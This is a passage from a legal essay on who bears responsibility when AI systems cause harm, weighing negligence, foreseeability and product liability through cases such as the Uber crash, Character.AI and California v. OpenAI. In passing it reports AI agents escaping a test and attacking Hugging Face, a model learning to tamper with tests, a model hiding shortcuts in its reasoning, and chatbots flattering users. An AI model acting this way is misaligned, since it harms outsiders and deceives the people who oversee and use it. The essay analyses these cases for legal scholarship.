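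Hilbert could accept most of this, since he writes that people rarely intend the harmful output and that it is enough for harm of that category to have been foreseeable. But then blame depends on foreseeability, and intention only helps us find the people to question. An unbroken chain of intentional acts is easy to find and does not by itself establish blame, since one leads from every getaway car back to its designers, and nobody blames them for the robbery.

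Some links in the chain are also unintentional, such as Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. Somebody could have checked the training run, and we may criticise them for the oversight, but an oversight does not fit Hilbert's claim that each layer is a deliberate act. The same goes for a missing safety test that nobody considered.

### When models set goals for other models

The chain becomes longer when developers let one model write the objectives or rewards for another. In 2004, Matthias raised a similar worry about programs that evolve other programs, which put a layer of machine-written code between programmers and their product. Hilbert replies that automation of this kind lengthens the chain but doesn't break it, because people gave the supervising model its own goal. He allows one exception, a system that could replace its objective so completely that nothing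 in the new one derived from any human goal. He writes that no such system exists and that an advanced AI would probably resist becoming one, because changing its goals would make it harder to achieve its current ones.

This is right about where the goals come from, but it shows little about blame. Suppose an engineer asks one model to write rewards that will make a second model better at programming. The first model writes a reward for passing tests, and the second learns to tamper with the tests. The engineer didn't choose that reward and may not have read it, but did choose the first model, tell it what to do and decide how much of its work to check, much as a manager does with a new employee. We can reasonably blame a manager who never checks a new employee's work, and we can blame an engineer who never checks the model's work for the same reason.

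After several rounds, the supervising model may have been trained by earlier models, a different engineer may be using it, and whoever set the original goal may have left the company. The chain is still unbroken in Hilbert's sense, but nobody at its beginning could have foreseen the result. A responsibility gap could therefore open long before any system invents a goal from nothing. That depends on whether the people now in charge can still inspect what the system is rewarding, and whether they stop if they can't. Responsibility then falls mainly on those who decide to continue the training or release the result.

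### Blaming the nearest person

People who worry about responsibility gaps can make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame for its failure. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by collapsing.

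The best-known example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and some months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

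In its 2019 report, the board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and it attributed these failings to the company's poor safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests.

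The criminal cases were much narrower. A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

Vasquez's case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have braked, and investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she had no say over the software, the brakes or the staffing, and Uber could have expected that someone sitting alone in a car that mostly drove itself would get distracted. She deserved some of the blame, but she alone was held criminally responsible, partly because one person looking at a phone fits the definition of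 an offence more easily than a company's safety culture does.

### Blaming the model

Companies can now blame the model, which is even closer to the accident than the operator. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reverses Elish's idea and suggests that the machine has become the crumple zone: "the model absorbs the blame, in explanation if not in law". Saying that a model "went rogue" means that it crossed a line people had drawn, in a situation they had not foreseen. Singhal finds the same habit in California's law on frontier AI, whose definition of a critical safety incident includes certain cases of a model deceiving its developer but does not mention anyone who prompted or configured the model.

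The qualification "if not in law" matters because California sued OpenAI, not the agents, over the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators also have to describe what a model did and why, or nobody can fix the model. Singhal's complaint is fair when the explanation ends with the model's behavior. OpenAI's report on the attack comes close to this, since it is mostly about the agents.

Some researchers would go further and hold certain AI agents legally liable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent with a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owners are out of reach, although no one thinks the ship is conscious. A court could likewise shut the agent down or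 confiscate its money.

This might help victims when no owner can be found, as a compensation fund might. If the developer is known, it would be a poor substitute for suing the developer, because the developer could limit its losses by giving the agent very little money. Somebody must also have released the ownerless agent without arranging for anyone to take it over. That person may be dead or hard to trace, but this does not show that nobody was ever responsible.

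### Whom the public blames

If blaming a machine protects the people behind it, those who blame machines more should blame people less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online experiments on public reactions, with 1,153 participants in the United States. In one, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. The system gave no reason, cited the applicant's lack of experience, or cited the fact that she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

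The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 participants, were set in a hospital, where an AI system judged that Taylor's case was not urgent. After a long wait, she either received medication or died. This design let the researchers separate the unfairness of a decision from the harm it did.

An ordinary explanation made almost no difference to how much blame participants assigned, which is evidence against the hope that explainable AI alone will direct blame to the right people. A sexist or racist explanation increased blame mostly for the developer, while Taylor's death increased it mostly for the hospital. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended far more on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed. Other things being equal, participants who wrote about the system as the decision-maker gave it about 1.8 points more blame, and those who rejected the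 idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less.

The participants who blamed the machine blamed the developer no less and, if anything, slightly more, by about a third of a point. People also thought it was mainly a job for humans to make sure the decision was right. In the hiring experiment, they rated this duty at 2.7 for the system, 4.1 for its developer and 4.0 for the company.

These results make it less likely that the public will accept a machine as a scapegoat, but the experiments date from before AI agents were common, and the stories were short and invented. The stories also named the developer and the user, and participants answered questions about each. Someone who reads only that a rogue AI broke into a company would have to think of the people behind it unprompted. The experiments also could not show whether people would have blamed an individual operator like Vasquez,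 because the user in every story was an organisation.

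## Negligence and foreseeability

Even a careful developer can release a model that hurts somebody, so courts need a standard for how much care is enough. American courts mostly use negligence law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. According to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only tort that clearly covers AI developers today.

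A company can be negligent without intending the harm or noticing the risk, so "nobody chose it" is not a defence by itself. But the injured person has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. Each of these is harder to prove when the harm came from behaviour nobody chose.

### Losses without a duty

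A company that creates a risk of physical injury usually owes a duty of care to everyone it might foreseeably injure. Chatbots and agents often cause financial or emotional harm instead, and courts recognise a duty to avoid those harms only in narrow circumstances.

Suppose a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human fraudster would be liable for deceit, but deceit requires intent, and nobody at the developer intended to deceive the customer. The customer could sue for negligence, but has lost only money, which negligence law generally doesn't compensate. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a wrong audit report and a lender relied on it, yet New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Ramakrishnan compares the developer with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving tips. The trader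 owes nothing to people who follow the tips and lose money, even if that was foreseeable. The present rule treats the developer like the parrot's owner, although a fraudulent sales agent seems very different from a talkative parrot.

Because the law protects some interests mainly against deliberate harm, a victim may have no claim when software causes the harm and no person intended it. Ramakrishnan would fill this responsibility gap with a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress as too broad, because it might make OpenAI liable for retiring GPT-4o, which some users mourned like a friend.

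The same problem could affect a negligence claim by Hugging Face. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the stolen data as fairly benign because it was answers to a test. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating and repairing the damage, but OpenAI could argue that this was a purely financial loss. Hugging Face could recover these costs more easily if a court treated the break-in as an injury to its property.

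Some claimants never used the product. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a suit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene while she was being harassed and threatened. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which is more often used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. She alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to her and "other foreseeable victims".

### How much care is enough

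In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for breach, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a test for flattery would cost $200,000 and would remove a 2 percent chance of $30 million in harm. The expected harm is $600,000, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance were only 0.5 percent, the expected harm would be $150,000 and skipping the test would be reasonable.

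The probability of harm, P, is usually unknown when nobody chose the behaviour, and a developer that never looks for the behaviour has no estimate to produce in court. Judges therefore ask what a reasonable developer would have found out, so failing to look can itself be a breach. People still disagree about how much testing is reasonable, but the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing, as it did in computer security.

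A developer can't defend itself solely by showing that its competitors do the same thing. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The same reasoning would apply if the maker of the health score argued that predicting costs was common practice.

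#### Proving it from outside

The company usually holds the evidence of carelessness. A claimant can demand documents once a suit is under way, but this is slow and expensive, and the cost lowers the settlement the claimant will accept. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, a jury should be free to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts already allow such inferences in other cases, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court could similarly find fault without examining the software when a self-driving car runs a red light.

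The inference of carelessness is weaker for very rare behaviour, because even thorough testing can miss it. Ramakrishnan's milder version allows for this, since the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care. That seems fair where only the developer has the test records, though it moves negligence close to strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness.

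One advantage of making claimants prove carelessness is that they uncover what the company knew. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity deters companies more than the damages do. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of safety researchers. But settlements can end this process early. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five suits over harm to teenagers before any jury had heard the evidence.

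Negligence law, like the collective knowledge doctrine, may discourage developers from studying risks, because claimants can use the findings against them. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

### Causation depends on the standard of care

The claimant must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. Whether the claimant can do so depends heavily on what proper care was. For example, the invented company released version E of its chatbot, which flatters users in 22 replies out of 100. Suppose one of these replies persuades a user to stop taking essential medicine, and the user sues.

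If a reasonable company would have blocked any version that flattered in more than 10 percent of replies, it would have released version C, which flatters in 9 percent. If E flatters whenever C would, then 13 of every 22 flattering replies from E would have been candid under C, so there is a 59 percent chance (13 ÷ 22) that proper care would have prevented this flattering reply. That is more likely than not, so the user wins on this point.

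If the reasonable limit had been 15 percent, the company would have released D, which flatters in 14 percent of replies. The chance would then be 8 ÷ 22, or 36 percent, and the user would lose. In both cases, the company was careless and the reply did the same damage.

Numbers are rarely this clear in real cases. A patient left out of the programme because of their health score could ask for a new ranking based on health instead of cost, which might show that they should have been included. They would still have to prove that the extra nurses and appointments would have kept them well.

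A developer can again appeal to chance here, arguing that a carefully trained model could have had the same flaw. This argument works only if the developer is accused of careless training. If the accusation is that nobody tested for the flaw before release, the flaw's origin does not matter, provided a reasonable test would have found it.

### How finely must someone foresee the harm?

In a negligence case, foreseeability helps determine to whom a company owes a duty, which precautions are reasonable, and whether the harm is too remote from the carelessness. Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how one describes it. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scoring check that did not exist, but it could much more easily have foreseen that agents skilled at hacking would attack something outside the test.

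Courts in English-speaking countries generally require only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Britain's highest court found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable. American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

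In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to AI agents. They argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it, so a company can't cite that unpredictability to deny that the harm was foreseeable. They add that incidents of agents exceeding their instructions are now public, and that companies deploying agents ought to know about them. Another reason to agree with them is that, if liability required a developer to foresee the exact output, the developers who understood their models least would have the best defence.

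ChatGPT's scale supports the same conclusion. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 630,000 of 900 million users by Hilbert's calculation. If the share was similar in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, the flattering update was being rolled out to about 350,000 such people. OpenAI published the estimate later and may not have had the figure at the time. But foreseeing harm didn't require knowing which users would suffer it, as with a drug's side effects.

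#### The case for a narrower test

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Every developer knows that an AI system might do something bad. If that knowledge were enough to establish foreseeability, developers would be liable for nearly everything, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. Hindsight makes this problem worse, because people who know what happened find it hard to imagine that nobody expected it.

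Judges also disagree about what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Workers nearby could have foreseen a splash, but the cover reacted with the heat and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, burning a man. An English court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and rejected his claim. That decision is hard to reconcile with the view that a burn from an exploding lamp is the same kind of harm as an ordinary burn from a lamp.

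The best way to limit the choice of description for a harm is to ask what each description would have allowed the developer to do. A description is too narrow if no one could have known it beforehand, and too broad if it doesn't suggest any particular precaution.

| Incident | Too narrow | Useful | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | This reply encourages this user's rash decision | A chatbot rewarded for approval endorses users' harmful plans | A chatbot upsets people |
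| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents attack this company to study a scorer | Agents skilled at hacking leave a test and attack outsiders | An AI system breaks a law |
| Health score | This patient misses a place in the programme | A score based on cost underrates sick people with poor access to care | Software makes mistakes |

The middle column lists three possible measures: a test for flattery, better isolation of the agents, and a comparison between scores and medical records. At that level, OpenAI had strong warnings of the first two harms. The case against the maker of the health score is slightly weaker because there is no evidence that anyone had told the maker about the problem, but unequal access to care in the United States was well known.

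A narrower test still protects developers when a harm is new in kind. The first company to accidentally penalise a model's written reasoning might fairly have said that it had no reason to expect the model to start hiding its shortcuts. That excuse no longer works soon after someone publishes the problem. In November 2026 several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over loss of control of their models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Whatever the outcome of the suit, a developer whose agent does something similar next year will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

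### Engagement before a jury: K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury considered a similar problem in a social media case in early 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court papers as K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She alleged that features meant to keep her watching had made her addicted and damaged her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, but they settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, as the defendants.

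The companies relied on Section 230, a federal law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that it covers publishing decisions but not design decisions. Hilbert explains that claims over beauty filters, the pursuit of engagement and weak age checks could therefore continue. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the danger.

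In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It also found that they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which California requires for punitive damages, and added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing the total to $6 million. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal.

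Nobody at either company had decided to harm K.G.M., and presumably nobody wanted children to become ill. Her lawyers argued that the harm followed from the companies' pursuit of engagement. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* compares the verdict with one against Meta in New Mexico and concludes that both juries were deciding whether Meta's design made the harm "foreseeable, systematic, and profitable". In both trials, jurors saw internal evidence of what Meta knew. That evidence helps explain the punitive damages, since in California a company can act with malice by consciously disregarding a danger to others, even if it doesn't want anyone to get hurt.

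The verdict helps people suing over chatbots trained on approval, but it is a limited guide. Flattery can emerge from training without anyone planning it, unlike infinite scrolling, which somebody designs, so claimants in a chatbot case would have to point to decisions such as rewarding thumbs-up clicks or launching without a test. A jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts, but many more juries may face the issue because the social media litigation includes about 10,000 individual injury cases and nearly 800 brought by school districts.

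### California v. OpenAI

The California Attorney General alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.

The state bases its suit on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not negligence, even though the circumstances sound like those of a negligence case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the community. Unlike a negligence claim, neither requires the state to show that it was itself injured. The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up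 to $2,500 for each violation, so the number of violations could be an important issue.

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, California wants a court to impose penalties on OpenAI and order it to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices and give up any profits from the practices at issue. These remedies suit a pipeline that may keep producing dangerous behaviour better than compensation for one attack would, though they might not help Hugging Face.

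OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same problem may support an argument that the company was as careful as its competitors. But if every major lab knows that agents can act against instructions, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack. A spokesperson also told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards, had created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions, and would keep working with the attorney general. At the start of December 2026, less than three weeks after the state filed the case, no court had ruled on any of these issues.

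The evidence that agents had escaped and misused other people's resources before July supports the claim that this kind of harm was "entirely foreseeable", but not that the scale of the attack or the way about 700 agents cooperated was. California probably doesn't need to prove that the scale and cooperation were foreseeable, but a court deciding what OpenAI should have done will have to consider whether precautions against a single escaping agent would have stopped hundreds working together.

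Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, and its ten claims include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the National Law Review (2026). Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which would test whether a court will hold the people who made the decisions responsible as well as the company.

### The defence that the AI did it

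Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets a defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. Although a developer can't use the defence that the agent acted on its own, it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do what it did. A good lawyer will often be able to recast the first defence as the second.

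AB 316 matters for causation. Courts sometimes treat a person's deliberate harmful act as breaking the link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the result. If someone leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it, usually only the burglar has to pay. Without AB 316, a developer might have asked a court to treat an AI agent like the burglar. The law appears to rule out that argument but still let the developer make it about a human who misused the agent.

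Even before AB 316, courts were unlikely to accept the simple excuse that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. AB 316 could make a difference in cases of deliberate attacks by agents, where the law is less settled.

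### Liability without the company's own carelessness

Some legal claims do not depend on what the company should have foreseen. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. He got none of them and sued Workday for discrimination. American discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had given it part of the job of rejecting candidates.

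The "agent" in *Mobley v. Workday* is the company, not the software. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but kept the claim that its software rejected some groups disproportionately. Such a claim requires neither intent nor carelessness, so it suits bias that entered through data or a proxy metric. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. That decision did not settle whether Workday had discriminated, and the 2024 ruling, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, only allowed the claim to proceed. Hilbert therefore goes too far in writing that the court held the company liable.

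#### Treating the model like an employee

Several scholars, including Diamantis, would extend to AI systems the vicarious liability that employers bear for their employees' torts. This would help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, because the developer would be liable as if an employee had committed the fraud.

Ramakrishnan accepts this advantage but finds the comparison with employees unreliable. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, vicarious liability probably would not cover the fraud, because it falls outside the job. A model that anyone can download is another difficulty, because it no longer acts for its developer once it runs on somebody else's computer.

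The comparison can also reward the wrong design. Suppose a user tells one chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later, she asks another of the same company's chatbots about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no access to the first conversation, so it wasn't "negligent", and vicarious liability would not apply. The company might have been liable if it had offered only one chatbot. Liability should depend on whether the company should have watched for such signs across both.

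The standard of care for a model is also unclear. One could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but if nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the professional standard, so the model can never fall below it.

Some of this dispute concerns whether AI systems have intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that these systems have none, and that courts should therefore use objective standards such as reasonable care, which don't depend on a state of mind. They argue that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human agent with software. Ramakrishnan replies that a system that pursues means to its goals has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. The disagreement has little effect on the outcome, because both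 sides support negligence law and would ask whether the people who designed or used the system took reasonable care.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne points out that if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from AI agents, negligence law leaves some victims with nothing, because a careful company doesn't have to pay. The law already addresses this problem for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, by making whoever carries them out liable for the resulting harm regardless of how careful they were.

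Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because safeguards will always be imperfect and because judges and juries would no longer have to interpret new research to decide what counted as reasonable care. Companies would also have to bear the cost of their experiments instead of passing it to the public. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine developed around injuries and property damage, so a court would have to extend it to cover stolen data or lost money. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to apply strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

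Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for caution about strict liability. Courts don't normally hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. An activity that becomes common usually stops counting as abnormally dangerous, and powerful models are spreading quickly. Abnormally dangerous abilities are also hard to identify, since finding flaws in simple code, finding them in complex code and attacking a power grid differ mainly in how much harm is likely. A model that can hack may help more defenders than attackers, and a court could weigh that benefit under negligence but would mostly ignore it under strict liability. Blycha and colleagues add that companies may avoid using AI agents altogether if they can't manage or insure the risk.

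These objections are strongest against strict liability for selling or releasing models in general. They are much weaker against strict liability for OpenAI's tests in July 2026, because no buyer misused those agents and very few organisations run thousands of hacking agents with the usual safeguards switched off. A narrow rule for tests of that kind could avoid most of the problems Ramakrishnan describes.

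It is less clear that a strict liability rule would have been necessary. Abnormally dangerous activities are supposed to remain dangerous even with reasonable care, but OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its ordinary product instructions and software would have removed nearly all of the agents' tendency to break into outside systems. If that is right, an ordinary negligence claim could cover the carelessness, and strict liability would mainly spare the victim from having to prove it.

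Congress could settle some of these issues by statute. One Senate bill would require certain platforms to take reasonable care when designing features that increase children's engagement, but the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, without that duty. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the autumn of 2026, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse the systems. They hoped this would give companies a stronger reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would be harder to design, because serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. If nobody ordered an attack, prosecutors would have to show that somebody knew of the danger and went ahead, unless Congress made it an offence to test advanced models without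 specified precautions.

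## Product liability: defect instead of fault

Product liability depends mainly on the product, whereas criminal law and negligence law depend on what people knew or should have known. A product is legally defective if it is less safe than it should be. If a defect hurts somebody, the product's maker has to pay, even if nobody at the company was careless.

American courts developed this doctrine for factory goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she could not show what the bottling company had done wrong. She won because the court let the jury infer carelessness, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the company should be liable even if it had not been careless. He reasoned that a maker is in the best position to reduce hazards and can spread the cost of injuries over its prices, while a customer can hardly investigate a factory. California's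 supreme court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed.

Traynor's reasons apply at least as well to a trained model. Someone hurt by version E, the flattering one of the company's five chatbots, could not find out who picked the metric or left the column for flattery blank. If E is defective, she doesn't need to, because the company has to pay whether or not anyone there deserves blame.

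### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law, called Restatements, that courts often follow. Its 1998 Restatement on product liability divides defects into three kinds. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a *design defect* if its design makes every unit too dangerous, and a *warning defect* if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

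Claimants would prefer to prove a manufacturing defect, because the maker is then liable even if it took all possible care. Although every user of a chatbot gets the same model, which seems to rule out such a defect, a claimant could argue that the flattering GPT-4o departed from its intended design, because OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. A court would probably reject this argument. Guidelines describe how a company hopes its model will behave, unlike a blueprint, which a factory can follow. If every failure to meet such guidelines counted as a manufacturing defect, hardly any defects would still be classed as design defects.

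The argument is stronger when the training itself went wrong. In the run at Google, the computer carried out a different training procedure from the one the engineers intended, much like a factory machine set to the wrong temperature. If Google had released the resulting model, a claimant could have argued that it had a manufacturing defect.

Defects that arise by chance in training are harder to classify. Some of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers performed much worse than others on pixelated pictures only because their random seeds differed. If a developer released one of the worst, "design defect" would seem a better description than "a bad unit from a good design", because the developer copies that one model to every customer and could have trained several and compared them.

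The easiest precaution for a developer is to warn users that its chatbot may flatter them, but the warning might not help much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people trust a model more, so the users who most need the warning may be the least likely to think it applies to them.

### Judging a design

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test suits glaring failures, since nobody expects a homework helper to encourage a child's suicide. It is less suited to flattery, because people base their expectations on the chatbots they already use, and if all of those flatter, one more will surprise nobody. Patients had no expectations of a health score they had never heard of. California's supreme court decided in *Soule v. General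 Motors* (1994) that the test works only where people can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be, which excludes many technical questions.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The 1998 Restatement requires the claimant to show that the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Not every state requires this. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

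The risk-utility test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and many scholars think that design liability is largely the same as negligence. This is partly true. The Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have predicted what its model learned. But the claimant no longer has to show which employees knew about a risk or how they behaved, only that a better design was available.

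#### What an alternative design is for a trained model

A claimant has to propose a change to the pipeline and show that it would have produced a safer model, because nobody can redesign a model's parameters by hand the way an engineer can redraw a ladder with a wider base.

The most obvious change is a different reward. OpenAI could have left out the thumbs-up signal or given it less weight. Meta already had two alternatives to the version with too many goodbyes. Obermeyer and colleagues built their own alternative to the health score by predicting chronic conditions instead of costs, but they had the hospital's data. Someone suing over a large chatbot could rarely afford to retrain it and would usually have to find a version the company had already made. A new reward can also introduce new faults, which nobody will see until the training is finished.

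Testing a model doesn't change it, so *another test* is not strictly a design. But a launch gate affects which model the company releases, so the claimant can point to the version that would have passed the test, such as version C in the five-version company.

The company might defend E by pointing out that users approved 68 percent of its replies and 64 percent of C's. This advantage comes entirely from flattery. If users approve 90 percent of the flattering replies from either version, approved replies without flattery make up 48.2 percent of E's output (68 − 19.8) and 55.9 percent of C's (64 − 8.1). By that measure C, the safer version, was also more useful, and E would easily fail the risk-utility test.

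A *delayed release* is the weakest candidate for an alternative design. The update that OpenAI launched in April 2025 would have been the same product in May unless somebody had used the time to change it, so a complaint about haste belongs in negligence. But a delay would have left users with the previous version, which is a good alternative design because OpenAI had already built it. Judging by the earlier emails to Sam Altman, that version may have been only somewhat safer.

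### Is a model a product?

These tests apply only if a product caused the harm, and in American law a product has traditionally meant a tangible object. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one if the software failed to do what its designers intended. New Jersey's courts used a statistical model to help decide whom to release before trial, and in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) another appeals court declined to treat that model as a product. The health score did a similar job for hospitals, but a company sold it, which would help a claimant argue that it was a product.

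The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the app. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which would have given the company a First Amendment defence. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

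Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Conway's distinction between design and expression is difficult to apply to a trained model, because a flattering reply consists of words but the tendency to flatter comes from training. A sensible approach is to treat a single reply as expression and a tendency that appears across many conversations as design. The claimant would then need evidence of the model's general behaviour as well as a transcript of one user's conversation.

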